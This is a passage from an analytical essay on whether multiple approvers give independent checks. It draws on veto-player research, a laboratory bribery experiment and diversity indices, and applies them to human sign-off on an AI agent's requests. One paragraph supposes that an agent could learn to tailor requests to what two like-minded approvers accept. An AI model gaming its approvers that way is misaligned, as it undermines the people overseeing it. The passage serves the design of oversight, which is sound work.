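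In the model, a proposer puts forward a policy, a veto player passes or rejects it, and a voter then decides whether to keep them in office. Competent proposers always produce good policies, while incompetent ones do so half the time. Only a competent veto player can tell a good policy from a bad one. The voter finds out whether a policy was good only if the veto player passes it. In a presidential system, the voter elects the two separately and can keep one while replacing the other. In a parliamentary system, a single vote decides both, so the voter must keep or replace them together.

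If voters knew how able everyone was, they would always prefer separate elections, which give them more choices. But suppose they don't know, and that half of proposers and half of veto players are competent (Buisseret leaves the proportions open). Three policies in four are then good, and an incompetent veto player serves the voter best by passing everything. But if all incompetent veto players did so, only competent ones would reject policies, and a rejection would prove that the veto player was competent. With separate elections, the voter would respond to a rejection by keeping the veto player and replacing the proposer. An incompetent veto player can therefore look competent by rejecting a policy without grounds.

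A veto player gains nothing by rejecting policies for show when the voter must keep or replace the proposer and veto player together. A rejection still suggests that the veto player is competent, but it also suggests that the proposer isn't. If the voter gains 1 from each good policy and loses 1 from each bad one, an incompetent proposer with a competent veto player is worth 0.5 in the next round. Two newcomers are worth 0.625 on average, so the voter replaces both. A competent veto player who sees a bad policy will lose office even if it passes, because everyone would see it fail. The model's veto players care just enough about results to reject it.

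This model assumes that nobody wants a bad policy, so it applies to the error check but not the interest check. Buisseret notes that earlier work by Persson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about politicians who might abuse their office, finding that a conflict of interest between the two branches helps the voter because each polices the other. A second approver whose career is tied to the purchasing director's may do well enough on the invoice with an extra zero, and may waste less time on refusals meant to impress, but would be a poor choice to review the contract for the director's brother. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how often real approvers refuse things for show.

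### Friends and old connections

Approvers can also grow alike when nobody can appoint, fire or pay anybody else. Refusing a friend is unpleasant, and people who have spent twenty years in the same industry may think alike without any pressure. A test of independence that covers only jobs and contracts will miss both influences.

William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 decision, is an early example. According to Gorsuch's opinion, Humphrey, a former congressman, seems to have got the post in 1925 mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party. His close connections with lumber companies in the Northwest, which had recently suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, may also have helped. The law protected Humphrey from the president until Franklin Roosevelt ignored it and fired him, but it did nothing about his ties to the lumber companies. One man's career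 is weak evidence, and Gorsuch had a reason to choose this example because he was arguing that neutral experts never really ran these agencies.

The effect of friendship on votes is hard to measure because people tend to befriend those who already agree with them. Two directors from the same golf club may always vote together for reasons unrelated to the club. The cause doesn't affect the absorption rule, which depends only on what the two directors want. But it matters when the firm tries to fix the problem. Replacing one of them with a stranger helps if friendship caused the agreement, but not if the stranger comes from the same profession and holds the same views.

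### Paying for consent

A side deal can win the consent of an approver whose interests remain different, as when the insiders trade favours for the outsider's vote on a limit of 50. If such trades are easy and distance matters equally to everyone, bargaining could move the limit beyond 50. The best limit for the five members as a group is 62, the middle ideal, because the sum of their distances from the limit is smallest there. The insiders can move the limit from 20 to 62 with any favour the outsider values at a little over 22.

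If the outsider's seat were empty, the four insiders would settle on a limit between 62 and 65. So when bargaining costs nothing, the outsider's veto hardly affects the limit, although it does get the outsider a favour. This is a version of the Coase theorem, which says that under such bargaining, who holds a right affects who pays whom but not what happens.

Adding more outsiders may not lower the limit. With three outsiders who all want 30, the board of seven would still settle at 60. With four, it could settle anywhere between 30 and 60, and it would take five to guarantee 30. When side payments are easy, a board that needs everyone's consent behaves much like one that decides by majority.

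Actual deals to trade votes are harder to make because no court will enforce them, so the parties have to trust each other and keep any improper deal secret. Each extra person the insiders need to win over might report them. If each outsider has a one in four chance of reporting an approach, and they decide independently, one outsider will keep quiet 75% of the time, but three will all keep quiet only 42% of the time. By this estimate, extra outsiders matter more as possible witnesses than as vetoes. The calculation fails if the outsiders are friends or all owe their seats to the same person.

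Bargains between parties can keep a board mixed. For decades the US Senate tended to consider nominees to these commissions in pairs, one from each party, so each party accepted the other's nominee to get its own. The Partnership for Public Service reports that roughly 90% of the Federal Election Commission's members up to 2020 were confirmed this way. The arrangement depended on each party needing something from the other. In the first year or so after Trump returned to office, the Senate confirmed 12 new Republican members to federal boards and commissions and no Democrats.

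## Does a check weaken when the approvers share interests?

If approvers who want the same things are a weaker check, a government of like-minded parties should pass more laws than one whose parties are far apart. Political scientists have tested this on several decades of legislation and found only partial support, mainly for governments that need the votes of every party in them. Economists have tested a closer match to a sign-off board, using laboratory games where two officials must agree before they can do a favour in return for a bribe. In one game, adding a second official with a veto made corruption more common.

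### Labour laws in fifteen countries

In an early test, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted 75 significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions that fifteen West European countries adopted between 1981 and 1991. He also measured each government's ideological range, the distance on a left-right scale between its most left-wing and most right-wing parties. A single-party government has a range of zero. He could ignore the parties in between because, on a single scale, they would accept any change that both end parties accept.

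Governments with a wider range passed fewer laws. According to Ganghof, the most diverse government passed on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. This is a sizeable difference, because the average country adopted only five such laws in the whole period. But the result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and is not statistically significant without them. Three of the four stayed in office for a very long time and so had longer to pass laws.

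Ganghof also doubts that this test could have counted against the theory, because he thinks people would have blamed a contrary result on the crude measure of party positions. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts who had placed each party once on a general left-right scale, and two parties close together on that scale can still disagree about the length of the working week. Ganghof is probably right, but a crude measure usually hides a real relationship and seldom creates a false one, so the dependence on four governments is the bigger problem.

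### Governments with no party to spare

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, ran a much larger test. They coded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, or just under 18 per country per year. They drew these from more than 1,000 reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm. They took the parties' positions from election manifestos, which let the measured positions change from one election to the next. They also compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could not produce the result.

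Across all governments, the ideological range had practically no relationship with the number of reforms. But governments made about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and more when their position was further from that of the governments before them.

The result changed when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at minimal winning cabinets, which lose their majority if any party leaves. For these cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to about 14 at the widest. For all other governments, the estimated effect of range was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

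Their explanation is that researchers had been counting the wrong vetoes. Oversized coalitions include a party whose votes the others don't need, like the lawyer whose objection the sales director can ignore. A minority government, by contrast, needs votes from an opposition party that isn't on the list of governing parties. Tsebelis had argued that every coalition partner has a veto in practice, because passing a law against a partner's wishes does political damage. The results suggest that this damage is often too small to amount to a veto.

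Splitting the data after a disappointing first result can easily produce a false pattern. That is less likely here because other political scientists had already given reasons to expect the difference, and the same pattern had appeared in Tsebelis's labour-law data, where the effect was significant only for minimal winning cabinets. Still, the statistical model's fit improved only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1, when the researchers allowed the effect of range to differ by type of government.

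It is also hard to decide what counts as one reform. When Germany changed the rules for unemployed people over 55, Angelova and colleagues counted a new job subsidy and looser employment protection as two reforms, although both came in the same bill. A government that makes many small changes therefore looks more active than one that makes a single large change, whereas veto players theory is mostly about how far policy can move. They also didn't include the number of parties in the same analysis as the range, so their results can't confirm that a party in the middle adds no constraint.

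On the five-person board, with the limit at 20, adding the outsider cuts the range of acceptable new limits by three quarters, but the most divided minimal winning cabinets still made about two thirds as many reforms as the most united. Coalition parties may be choosing subjects on which they agree and trading favours on the rest. Manifestos may also be a poor guide to what parties will accept, in which case the true effect is larger than measured.

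Angelova and colleagues report that earlier follow-up studies of Tsebelis's result had mixed findings. Becher found that veto players constrained labour-market ministers in 20 rich democracies. Conley and Bekafigo found that range had only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann found no support for the theory in a study of how 17 countries ratified 52 international labour conventions.

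### When one party controls Washington

The United States seems to offer a simpler test, because one party sometimes holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, and at other times the parties share them. If shared interests weaken a check, more laws should pass under unified control. David Mayhew counted important laws for his 1991 book *Divided We Govern* and found no significant difference between unified and divided control.

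Tsebelis replied that unified control in the United States is an illusion because of the filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so an important bill almost always needs some support from the minority party, whoever is president. A bill with that support is unlikely to be vetoed, even by a president from the other party, and if it is, Congress will probably have the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto. So a different party can win an election without much change in whose consent a law needs.

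This reading of the Senate's rules is sensible and fits the theory, but it came after the simplest prediction had failed. If the minority party always has a veto, the approvers' interests never fully coincide, so comparing unified with divided government can't show whether shared interests matter. Mayhew's finding would then neither support nor refute the theory.

The same thing could happen to a firm that tests its sign-off board by replacing the outsider with an insider. Suppose the firm's bank also reviews every large payment and refuses the doubtful ones. The firm might see no change in the payments that go through and conclude that the outsider was useless, even though the bank was now refusing payments the outsider would have stopped.

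### Tax cuts after 1986

After the American tax reform of 1986, many countries rushed to cut their own rates under similar pressure. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger assumed that the demand for lower rates was roughly the same everywhere, so any difference in the size of the cuts should reflect how hard it was to pass them. They found that countries with more than one veto player made smaller cuts than countries with only one.

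Ganghof replies that whatever changed finance ministers' minds about high tax rates probably also changed the minds of other veto players in the same country. The number of veto players would then not matter, and he reports case studies and statistical evidence that it did not. Tsebelis had attributed Australia's large tax cut to single-party government, but the Australian Senate could reject tax bills, though it could not write or amend them. The cut therefore passed even though a second body could have blocked it.

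Ganghof's objection damages the claim that countries with more veto players change less, but it supports the idea that a veto has little effect when its holder agrees with the proposal. If researchers infer that the veto players agreed because the tax cut passed, the explanation is circular and can't be proved wrong. Ganghof warns that preferences are never directly visible and that researchers usually have to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain.

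### Which studies to believe

Most of the published tests that Ganghof reviewed support the theory. One of them, by Tsebelis and Chang, covered the budgets of 19 rich countries between 1973 and 1990 and found that spending shifted less where veto players were further apart. But the number of supportive studies is a weak guide, because researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a veto player. By 2003 the published indices included anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and ranked countries quite differently. Ganghof remarks that with so many indices, at least one is likely to correlate with whatever outcome a researcher wants to explain.

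He gives an example from research on welfare spending. One widely used index gave strong federalism and strong upper houses twice the weight of other obstacles, without a clear theoretical reason. This raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best fitted the argument. Other results point in the opposite direction. Joel Hellman studied the former communist economies and found that governments with more parties carried out more substantial reforms.

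Parties also choose their coalition partners, and Ganghof and Eppner found that they favour coalitions that already control a restrictive upper house. Parties that expect to agree on nothing rarely govern together, so the data contain few of the cases where a veto would matter most. This probably makes the measured effect of disagreement too small, though nobody can say by how much.

Even a perfect study that counts laws would not show how well vetoes protect against harmful proposals, which is what a firm most wants to know. The count doesn't distinguish between vetoes that stop bad laws and vetoes that stop good ones. Angelova and colleagues predict seven fewer reforms a year from a divided coalition, but some of the seven may have been foolish and others badly needed, perhaps during a recession. Measuring protection requires a setting in which the researcher knows which proposals are harmful.

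### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, created such a setting at the University of Munich. The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to agree before an organisation acts. Anti-corruption bodies and tax authorities often recommend it, although Schikora could find neither a theoretical analysis nor solid evidence that it reduces corruption.

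In his game, a briber has 12 units of money each round and can offer an official any whole number of them. The experimenter triples the offer, on the assumption that money is worth more to a poor official than to a rich firm. An official who rejects the bribe keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts keeps the whole tripled sum and then decides whether to do the favour. The favour costs the official 4 units, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24, compared with a public loss of 4 if the official takes the money and does nothing. The favour brings the briber and the official a net gain of 12 between them and costs the public an extra 20, so it always does more harm than good.

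A selfish official would take the money and do nothing, and a briber who expected this would offer nothing. But each briber faced the same official for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for another bribe. The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions never described the game as bribery. Each unit in the game was worth five euro cents, and 192 people took part.

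In some sessions two officials had to decide together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest option took effect, so either official could stop a corrupt deal by holding out.

Schikora ran one version in which each of the two officials received the full tripled bribe, and another in which they split both the bribe and the cost of the favour. The first version gave each official the same incentives as an official deciding alone, so any difference had to come from deciding together. The second is closer to real life, where a briber has to divide the money between two people.

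| Who decides | Average bribe offered (out of 12) | Corrupt deals completed | Deals both officials favoured at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone (two versions) | 3.2 | 25% | does not apply |
| Two officials, each paid the full bribe | 3.6 | 47% | 24% |
| Two officials who split the bribe | 4.2 | 42% | 22% |

If two officials each accept a quarter of deals and decide independently, both will accept the same deal about 6% of the time. The actual rate with two officials was at least 42%. Average earnings, after subtracting the harm to the public, fell from about €13 per participant to between €7 and €9.

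The officials' first choices help to explain why. If these had been final, 24% of deals would have succeeded in one version and 22% in the other, close to the 25% for an official alone. The second signature would have given almost no protection even if nobody had changed their mind. Most of the other deals began with both officials refusing, but about a third of all deals began with a disagreement. When each official received the full bribe, 73% of these disagreements ended in corruption, compared with 53% when they split it. In each case, the official who first refused could have blocked the deal by continuing to refuse. However, the first choices don't cleanly measure what each official would have done alone, because the pairs stayed together and had already influenced each other in earlier rounds.

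The messages show how the reluctant officials gave way. Schikora sorted 132 statements and found that 56% argued for a way to earn more from the briber, while about 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, the conversation usually moved on to an argument for keeping the briber happy. Schikora interprets this as two people being better than one at working out a profitable plan, which in this case was a corrupt one.

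Pairs were less likely than single officials to do the favour for a small bribe and more likely to do it for a large one. Schikora estimated that a bribe of 2 units succeeded 15% of the time with one official and 9% of the time with two who each received the full amount. For a bribe of 8, the figures were 56% and 72%. Some of the refusals were bargaining, as when one official advised a partner to refuse now so that the briber would learn to give more, so the record of refusals alone might have made the second signature seem effective.

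Under the absorption rule, a redundant approver changes nothing, but these second approvers made things worse. The rule can't account for that because its players never persuade each other. The evidence is limited to 16 pairs of officials in one version and 12 in the other. No official could be caught, and a fixed cost of 4 units stood in for the risk of punishment. The most important limit is that both officials always gained from the bribe. Schikora never gave the second signature to someone who would earn nothing from the deal or who belonged to the public that it harmed. So the experiment shows that a second approver with the same interests may not help, but not how much one with different interests would have helped.

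Two other experiments give a less clear answer. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, as when a company requires two managers to approve a payment. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the same people played repeatedly. The pairs may have been more honest, or just more careful with their money. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether talking corrupts a pair of officials by comparing pairs who could communicate with pairs who couldn't, and found no significant effect. This was a student's seminar paper, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that banning discussion would have prevented Schikora's result.

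### From coalitions and bribes to AI approvals

Divided coalition governments passed fewer reforms only when they needed every party's consent. This suggests asking whether a board can approve something without one of its members before asking whether the members disagree. If four signatures were enough on the five-person board, the four insiders could approve whatever they wanted even if the outsider objected at every meeting, just as an oversized coalition can pass reforms without its spare party.

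The legislative findings are less useful for judging individual approvals. Parties in a coalition negotiate over a few important laws a year and usually write the proposals themselves, while a person who approves an AI agent's requests may see dozens in a day and have written none of them. Politicians can also set aside subjects they disagree on, but an approver has to answer whatever request the agent sends. If divided approvers let through a third fewer payments, the firm would still have to find out whether the blocked payments were bad.

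Schikora's game is closer to an approval step, because someone proposes a deal and two people can each refuse it. The resemblance is strongest when both approvers benefit from what the agent does and somebody else bears the cost. Two sales managers whose bonuses depend on the same quarterly target are in roughly this position if an agent asks to offer customers terms that will hurt the firm next year. The resemblance is weakest when the approvers gain nothing either way, as with most routine purchases. In those cases the second signature is mainly a check for errors, which none of these studies measured.

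The briber in the game was a person, and no study described here put an AI agent in that role. But an agent may send requests to the same two approvers hundreds of times, which would give it far more chances to learn what they accept than the briber had in ten rounds. Even without intending to corrupt anyone, an agent trained on which requests people approved could learn to favour requests that suit both approvers. This would be easier to learn if the two approvers liked the same things.

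In Schikora's game, a unanimous "yes" often began as a disagreement. An organisation that stores only the final decision can't tell whether its second approver agreed from the start or gave in. If it also stores what each person chose before seeing the other's answer, it can at least count how often an objection disappears and check what happened to those payments afterwards.

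## How can independence be counted from what approvers want and who controls them?

A firm can estimate how independent its approvers are before they vote if it knows what each one wants or who controls them. Political scientists have devised several formulas for governments, and one that ecologists use for species can also be applied to people. Most of the formulas that produce a count give between one and two independent approvers for the five-person board. The ecologists' formula can give a higher figure because it depends on a number that the firm has to make up.

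### The gap between the two extremes

The simplest measure is the distance between the two approvers who disagree most. It is 10 among the four insiders (70 minus 60) and 40 when the outsider is included (70 minus 30). Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, gives the example of five veto players who want to spend 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 percent of national income on social programmes. The distance is 4, and the three players in the middle are not counted because the outer two absorb them.

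This measure needs only one number per person. A firm could ask each member privately for an ideal limit, though members who know how the firm will use the answer may exaggerate.

Jahn describes the distance as a stand-in for the winset, but it can be a poor one because it leaves out the direction of the disagreement. Suppose the firm replaces the outsider with someone who wants a limit of 110. The distance rises to 50, so the new board looks better than the old one. But if the current limit is 20, the newcomer will accept anything up to 200, and the board can raise the limit to nearly 100, just as the insiders could alone. The newcomer adds protection only against cuts to a limit that is already very high.

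The distance is also measured in units, here thousands of dollars, so a firm can't compare it with a disagreement about the number of payments per day or convert it into a number of approvers.

### When nobody knows what the approvers want

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, scored up to 157 countries on how constrained their governments were in changing policy, without measuring anyone's ideal point. He was interested in this because investors hesitate to build a power station if the rules may change once it is finished. He assumed that the status quo and each veto player's ideal point fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. He then calculated how wide a range of changes all the players would accept on average, and subtracted it from 1 to get the score.

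With two veto players, Henisz places the status quo and the players' two preferred policies at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on the line. The six possible orders are equally likely. In two of them the status quo is in the middle, so the players want to move in opposite directions and agree on no change, which gives a constraint of 1. In the other four the status quo is at one end. The nearer player is 1/4 away and accepts changes up to twice that distance, so the range of changes both accept is 1/2 and the constraint is also 1/2. The average over the six orders is 2/3.

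The same steps work for any number of players. With *n* veto players, the status quo is at one end of the line with probability 2/(*n* + 1), and the range they all accept is then 2/(*n* + 2). The constraint is therefore

1 − 4/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

Henisz does not print this formula, but it reproduces his published scores for two to five players, which are 2/3, 4/5, 13/15 and 19/21. He sets the score for a single player at 0 because a player who needs no one else's approval can always get exactly what they want.

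The second veto therefore raises the score by 0.67, the third by 0.13, the fourth by 0.07 and the fifth by 0.04. A firm that accepts the model should care much more about getting one independent approver than about getting a fourth.

Henisz treats branches of government that are completely aligned with the executive as if they did not exist. If we count a firm's four insiders the same way, they score 0, and the board with the outsider scores 2/3, the same as two independent approvers. Five independent approvers would score 0.90.

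Few parliaments are completely aligned with a president or completely opposed, so Henisz adjusts the score using a chamber's fractionalization, which is roughly the probability that two random members belong to different parties. If the president's party controls the only chamber, he multiplies 2/3 by the fractionalization. If the opposition controls it, he multiplies 2/3 by one minus the fractionalization. At a fractionalization of 1/4, a friendly chamber scores 1/6 and a hostile one 1/2. He reasons that a large, united majority is easy for its own leader to manage and hard for an opponent to split. Between 1990 and 1993, Guyana changed governments, the governing party's seats fell from 42 to 35, and the score rose from 0.24 to 0.37.

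Strangely, the adjustment can make a president facing two hostile chambers count as much freer than one whose allies control both. In Bolivia in 1990, the opposition controlled both chambers, each with a fractionalization of 0.74, and the score was 0.21. If the president's own party had controlled both chambers, with the same fractionalization, the formula in Henisz's *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (2015) would have given 0.59. The president facing hostile chambers might really be freer if the opposition were too divided to resist anything, but that seems a lot to infer from seat counts.

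The score would also mislead a firm. Suppose the chief executive and a five-member committee must both approve a change, the committee decides by majority, and four of its members always support the chief executive. Two members picked at random are on different sides 40% of the time, so the score is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. Yet the committee will never refuse what the chief executive wants. Henisz's adjustment allows for members of a governing party who rebel, but employees who can lose their jobs probably rebel less.

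Some evidence suggests that the index measures something real. Henisz found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher grew 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year faster, depending on the statistical method. But countries with strong political institutions tend to have other advantages, such as better schools, and a regression can only partly separate their effects. The result also doesn't show that constraints are good in every case. Henisz mentions German labour law and Brazilian public finances as areas where checks and balances locked in bad policies.

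The index is convenient for a firm because it requires no interviews, only a list of who has a veto and a judgment about who is aligned with whom. The result depends almost entirely on that judgment, since reclassifying the outsider as an ally of the chief executive lowers the board's score from 2/3 to 0.

### Counting blocs by size

Political scientists had a similar problem counting parties. Mexico had several parties in the 1970s, but one was so much larger than the rest that calling the country a multiparty system seemed wrong. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, proposed a count that takes size into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each party's share of the seats. Five equal parties give 5, and one party with all the seats gives 1.

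A firm can apply this to a sign-off board by replacing parties with blocs. Insiders hold four of the five seats, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.68, and the effective number of blocs is 1/0.68, or about 1.47. The seats are about as concentrated as if one and a half equal blocs held them.

Many different boards can have the same effective number. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a value of 3.00 can come from three parties, eight, or even 23.

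The choice of blocs affects the result more than the arithmetic does. If the insider who wants 70 acts alone, the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective number rises from 1.47 to 2.27.

The measure also goes wrong when everybody has a veto. If the firm adds five more insiders, the board has nine insiders and one outsider, and the effective number falls to 1.22, but the outsider can still refuse the same proposals as before. If the firm instead dismissed three of the original four insiders, the number would rise to 2.00 without giving the outsider any more power.

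Under majority rule, the count can be too high instead. In *The effective number of relevant parties*, Caulier and Dumont (2005) object that it stays above 1 even when one party has a majority and needs nobody else. *How we count counts* reports the same criticism, that the index gives small parties too much weight in this case. Caulier and Dumont keep the formula but replace each party's share of the seats with its share of the voting power, using an index that John Banzhaf designed in 1965. Banzhaf's index counts how often each party could change the result by switching its vote, across every possible combination of yes and no votes. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* gives an example in which parties with 30% and 10% of the votes have no power, because another party always decides the outcome alone.

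If the five-person board must be unanimous, the firm's vote matters only when the outsider votes yes, and vice versa. Each bloc therefore has half the voting power, and the effective number of approvers is 2.00. If four votes are enough, the outsider's vote never changes the result, so the firm has all the power and the effective number is 1.00. The seat-based count is 1.47 under both rules, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

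Voting power is still a poor measure of how hard it is to get a request approved. Five fully independent members have equal power under both simple majority and unanimity, so the effective number is 5.00 for each rule. But an AI agent's request needs three signatures under a simple majority and five under unanimity.

### Approvers who are partly alike

Putting people into blocs treats two members as either identical or completely different. Ecologists have the same problem when they measure biodiversity, because the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as diverse as six wildly different species. Leinster and Cobbold solve this in *Measuring diversity* by giving each pair of species a similarity between 0 and 1. The simplest version of their measure is 1 divided by the average similarity between two individuals picked at random, where the same individual can be picked twice.

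Suppose two insiders have a similarity of 0.8, and an insider and the outsider have a similarity of 0.2. There are 25 ways to draw two members in order. Five draws pick the same person twice (similarity 1), twelve pick two different insiders, and eight pick an insider and the outsider. The similarities add up to 5 + 9.6 + 1.6 = 16.2, so the average is 0.648 and its reciprocal is 1.54. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets this kind of value as the effective number of completely dissimilar species, so the board is equivalent to about one and a half completely dissimilar approvers. Without the outsider, the number would be 1.18. If the similarities were 1 within the firm and 0 between the firm and the outsider, it would be 1.47, the same as for blocs.

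The 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, and it is hard to see where a firm would get better figures. Leinster and Cobbold mention a standard way to turn a distance *d* into a similarity, e^(−*ud*), where the user chooses the constant *u*. With ideal limits measured in thousands of dollars, the same five members have an effective number of 1.13 when *u* is 0.01, 1.60 when it is 0.05, and 2.61 when it is 0.2. The constant sets how large a disagreement has to be before it matters, so a firm that picks it after seeing the results can get nearly any number it likes.

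The user must also decide how much weight to give unusual members by setting a parameter called *q*, which is 2 in the calculation above. With the invented similarities, the board scores 1.67 at *q* = 0, where the lone outsider counts most, and 1.39 when *q* is infinite and only the most typical members count. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the result for every value of *q* instead of choosing one.

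The effective number is more misleading for vetoes. If a sixth member who wants a limit of 50 joins, the number rises from 1.60 to 1.68 (with a constant of 0.05) because the newcomer is unlike everyone else. But the new veto adds nothing, since 50 is within the range of limits the others already want. Variety adds to the interest check only when it widens that range. A similarity measure could be more useful for the error check, if a firm measured how similar the members' mistakes are instead of their preferred limits.

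### Who can approve alone?

A firm can avoid most of these choices by counting the fewest separate controllers needed to approve something and the fewest needed to block it. A controller is anyone who can tell an approver how to vote or remove one who disobeys. If the five-person board requires unanimity, approval takes two controllers, the firm and the outsider, and either can block it alone.

If the rule changes to four out of five, the firm can approve proposals alone. The outsider can then neither block a proposal that the insiders support nor help pass one that they oppose. The firm might have a good reason for the change, such as letting the board act when someone is ill.

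The outsider matters only if approval requires more votes than the biggest bloc has. With three insiders and two outsiders from separate organisations, a four-out-of-five rule would always require at least one outsider's consent, and the board could still act if one member were away. Alternatively, the firm could keep its four insiders and require the outsider to be one of the four who sign, but then the board could approve nothing while the outsider was ill.

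Requiring more votes makes approval harder and blocking easier. With five fully independent approvers, unanimity takes five people to approve and one to block, a four-out-of-five rule takes four to approve and two to block, and a simple majority takes three to do either. A firm worried about an agent starting something dangerous should look at the number needed to approve.

The people listed as approvers don't always control the approvals. Suppose a payment needs five of nine electronic keys, and nine organisations each hold one. If one company runs the computers that store four of the keys, and the organisation with a fifth key once let the company use it and forgot to withdraw permission, the company can release the payment alone. To find out who controls the approvals, a firm would have to trace who can use each key and who can dismiss each approver.

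This count doesn't measure what the controllers want. An outsider who wanted a limit of 65 would still be a separate controller, and approval would still require two controllers, but the outsider's veto would block nothing that the insiders wouldn't already block. Control is also rarely complete. The insiders sometimes disagree with each other, so counting the firm as one controller slightly understates the check they provide.

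| Measure | Four insiders, all must agree | Five-person board, all must agree | Five-person board, four must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the extremes | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Henisz's score, insiders as one | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Effective number of blocs, by seats | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Effective number of blocs, by voting power | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Effective number with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
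| Fewest controllers who can approve | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the six measures do not change when the voting rule does, so a firm could weaken its board's rule from unanimity to four out of five and truthfully report the same figure on those measures.

### Why the measures rank the same systems differently

Suppose a second board had two members from separate companies who wanted limits of 60 and 65, and both boards required unanimity. The five-person board would score higher on distance, 40 to 5. The two-person board would score higher on blocs by seats, 2.00 to 1.47, and the boards would tie on the number of controllers. The results differ because distance depends on what members want, blocs by seats on how many seats each bloc has, and the number of controllers on whom members answer to.

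The same thing happens with countries. Jahn compared nine indices for 23 rich democracies between 1950 and 2005 using correlations, where 1 means two indices move in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. Tsebelis's measure of distance had a correlation of 0.40 with Henisz's index when that index covered three branches of government, but only 0.19 when it also covered the courts and regional governments. Jahn concludes that a study is invalid if it uses Henisz's index but interprets the results with Tsebelis's theory.

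Part of the difference comes from whom each researcher counts. Manfred Schmidt's index gives a country one point for each of six features, including federalism, a strong second chamber, an independent central bank and membership of the European Union. It ignores preferences, so a central bank that agrees with the government counts as much as one that opposes it. Federalism and a strong second chamber often go together because the second chamber commonly represents the regions, so a country with both gets two points for what may be a single obstacle. Researchers also disagree about whether a feature helps or hinders governments, with Markus Crepaz treating proportional elections as a help and Uwe Wagschal treating them as an obstacle.

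Henisz and Tsebelis also get their preferences from different sources. Henisz uses hypothetical preferences, while Tsebelis uses experts' ratings of the parties. Jahn criticizes Tsebelis for averaging these ratings over several decades, which treats the parties' positions as fixed. According to Jahn, Tsebelis also had no data on Swiss parties and used data on Finnish parties instead, and he left out the United States and Greece.

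Jahn's index measures the same distance as Tsebelis's but takes the parties' positions from their election manifestos, so the positions can change over time. It also uses Swiss data for Switzerland and places each second chamber at the position of its middle member. The two indices have a correlation of only 0.58 for the countries and years they share. Jahn then extended his index to more second chambers and to the Finnish president, and the extended version had a correlation of 0.98 with the first. So in these countries, changing how preferences were measured seems to have mattered much more than adding veto players, perhaps because the governing parties absorbed many of the additions.

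Jahn takes the close match between his indices and Tsebelis's as a sign that his measure veto players more accurately than other indices do. This is weak support, because he built his indices on the same rule as Tsebelis's, so they could correlate highly and share the same mistakes.

A single assumption can reverse a ranking, even within one researcher's work. Henisz published two versions of his index that differ only in how they treat judges. One assumes that every country's judges oppose the government, and the other uses information on who appointed them. For 1990 to 1994, Britain scores 0.74 and India 0.51 in the first version, but Britain scores 0.29 and India 0.50 in the second.

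A firm is making an assumption when it relies on the organisation chart to decide that an approver is independent. It would be sensible to calculate the chosen measure twice, counting each doubtful member first as independent and then as part of the firm. For example, if the outsider on the five-person board used to work for the chief executive, the fewest controllers who can approve is two if the outsider is counted as independent and one if not, and the firm should report both numbers.

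## How can independence be estimated from approvers' votes and mistakes?

A firm that knows what its approvers want and who controls them can judge the interest check, but it learns little about the error check. Approvers who want the same thing can still catch each other's mistakes, often because they know different things. For example, a bookkeeper may notice that a supplier's bank account changed last week, while an engineer notices that the invoice lists a pump at ten times what it should cost.

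People with opposed interests can still miss the same problem. In a property sale, the buyer's and seller's lawyers will dispute most of the contract, but if both learned from the same outdated textbook, they can both miss an invalid clause. Likewise, the outsider on the five-person board may argue with the insiders about the spending limit while all five rely on a monthly report that omits half of the agent's spending.

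The only way to find this out is to look at how the approvers have behaved, and preferably at when they were wrong.

### How much related mistakes cancel

Researchers have studied this problem in combining forecasts and expert opinions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that sources with related errors give the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reached a similar result for experts, though in some cases the mathematics gives only a range for the smaller number.

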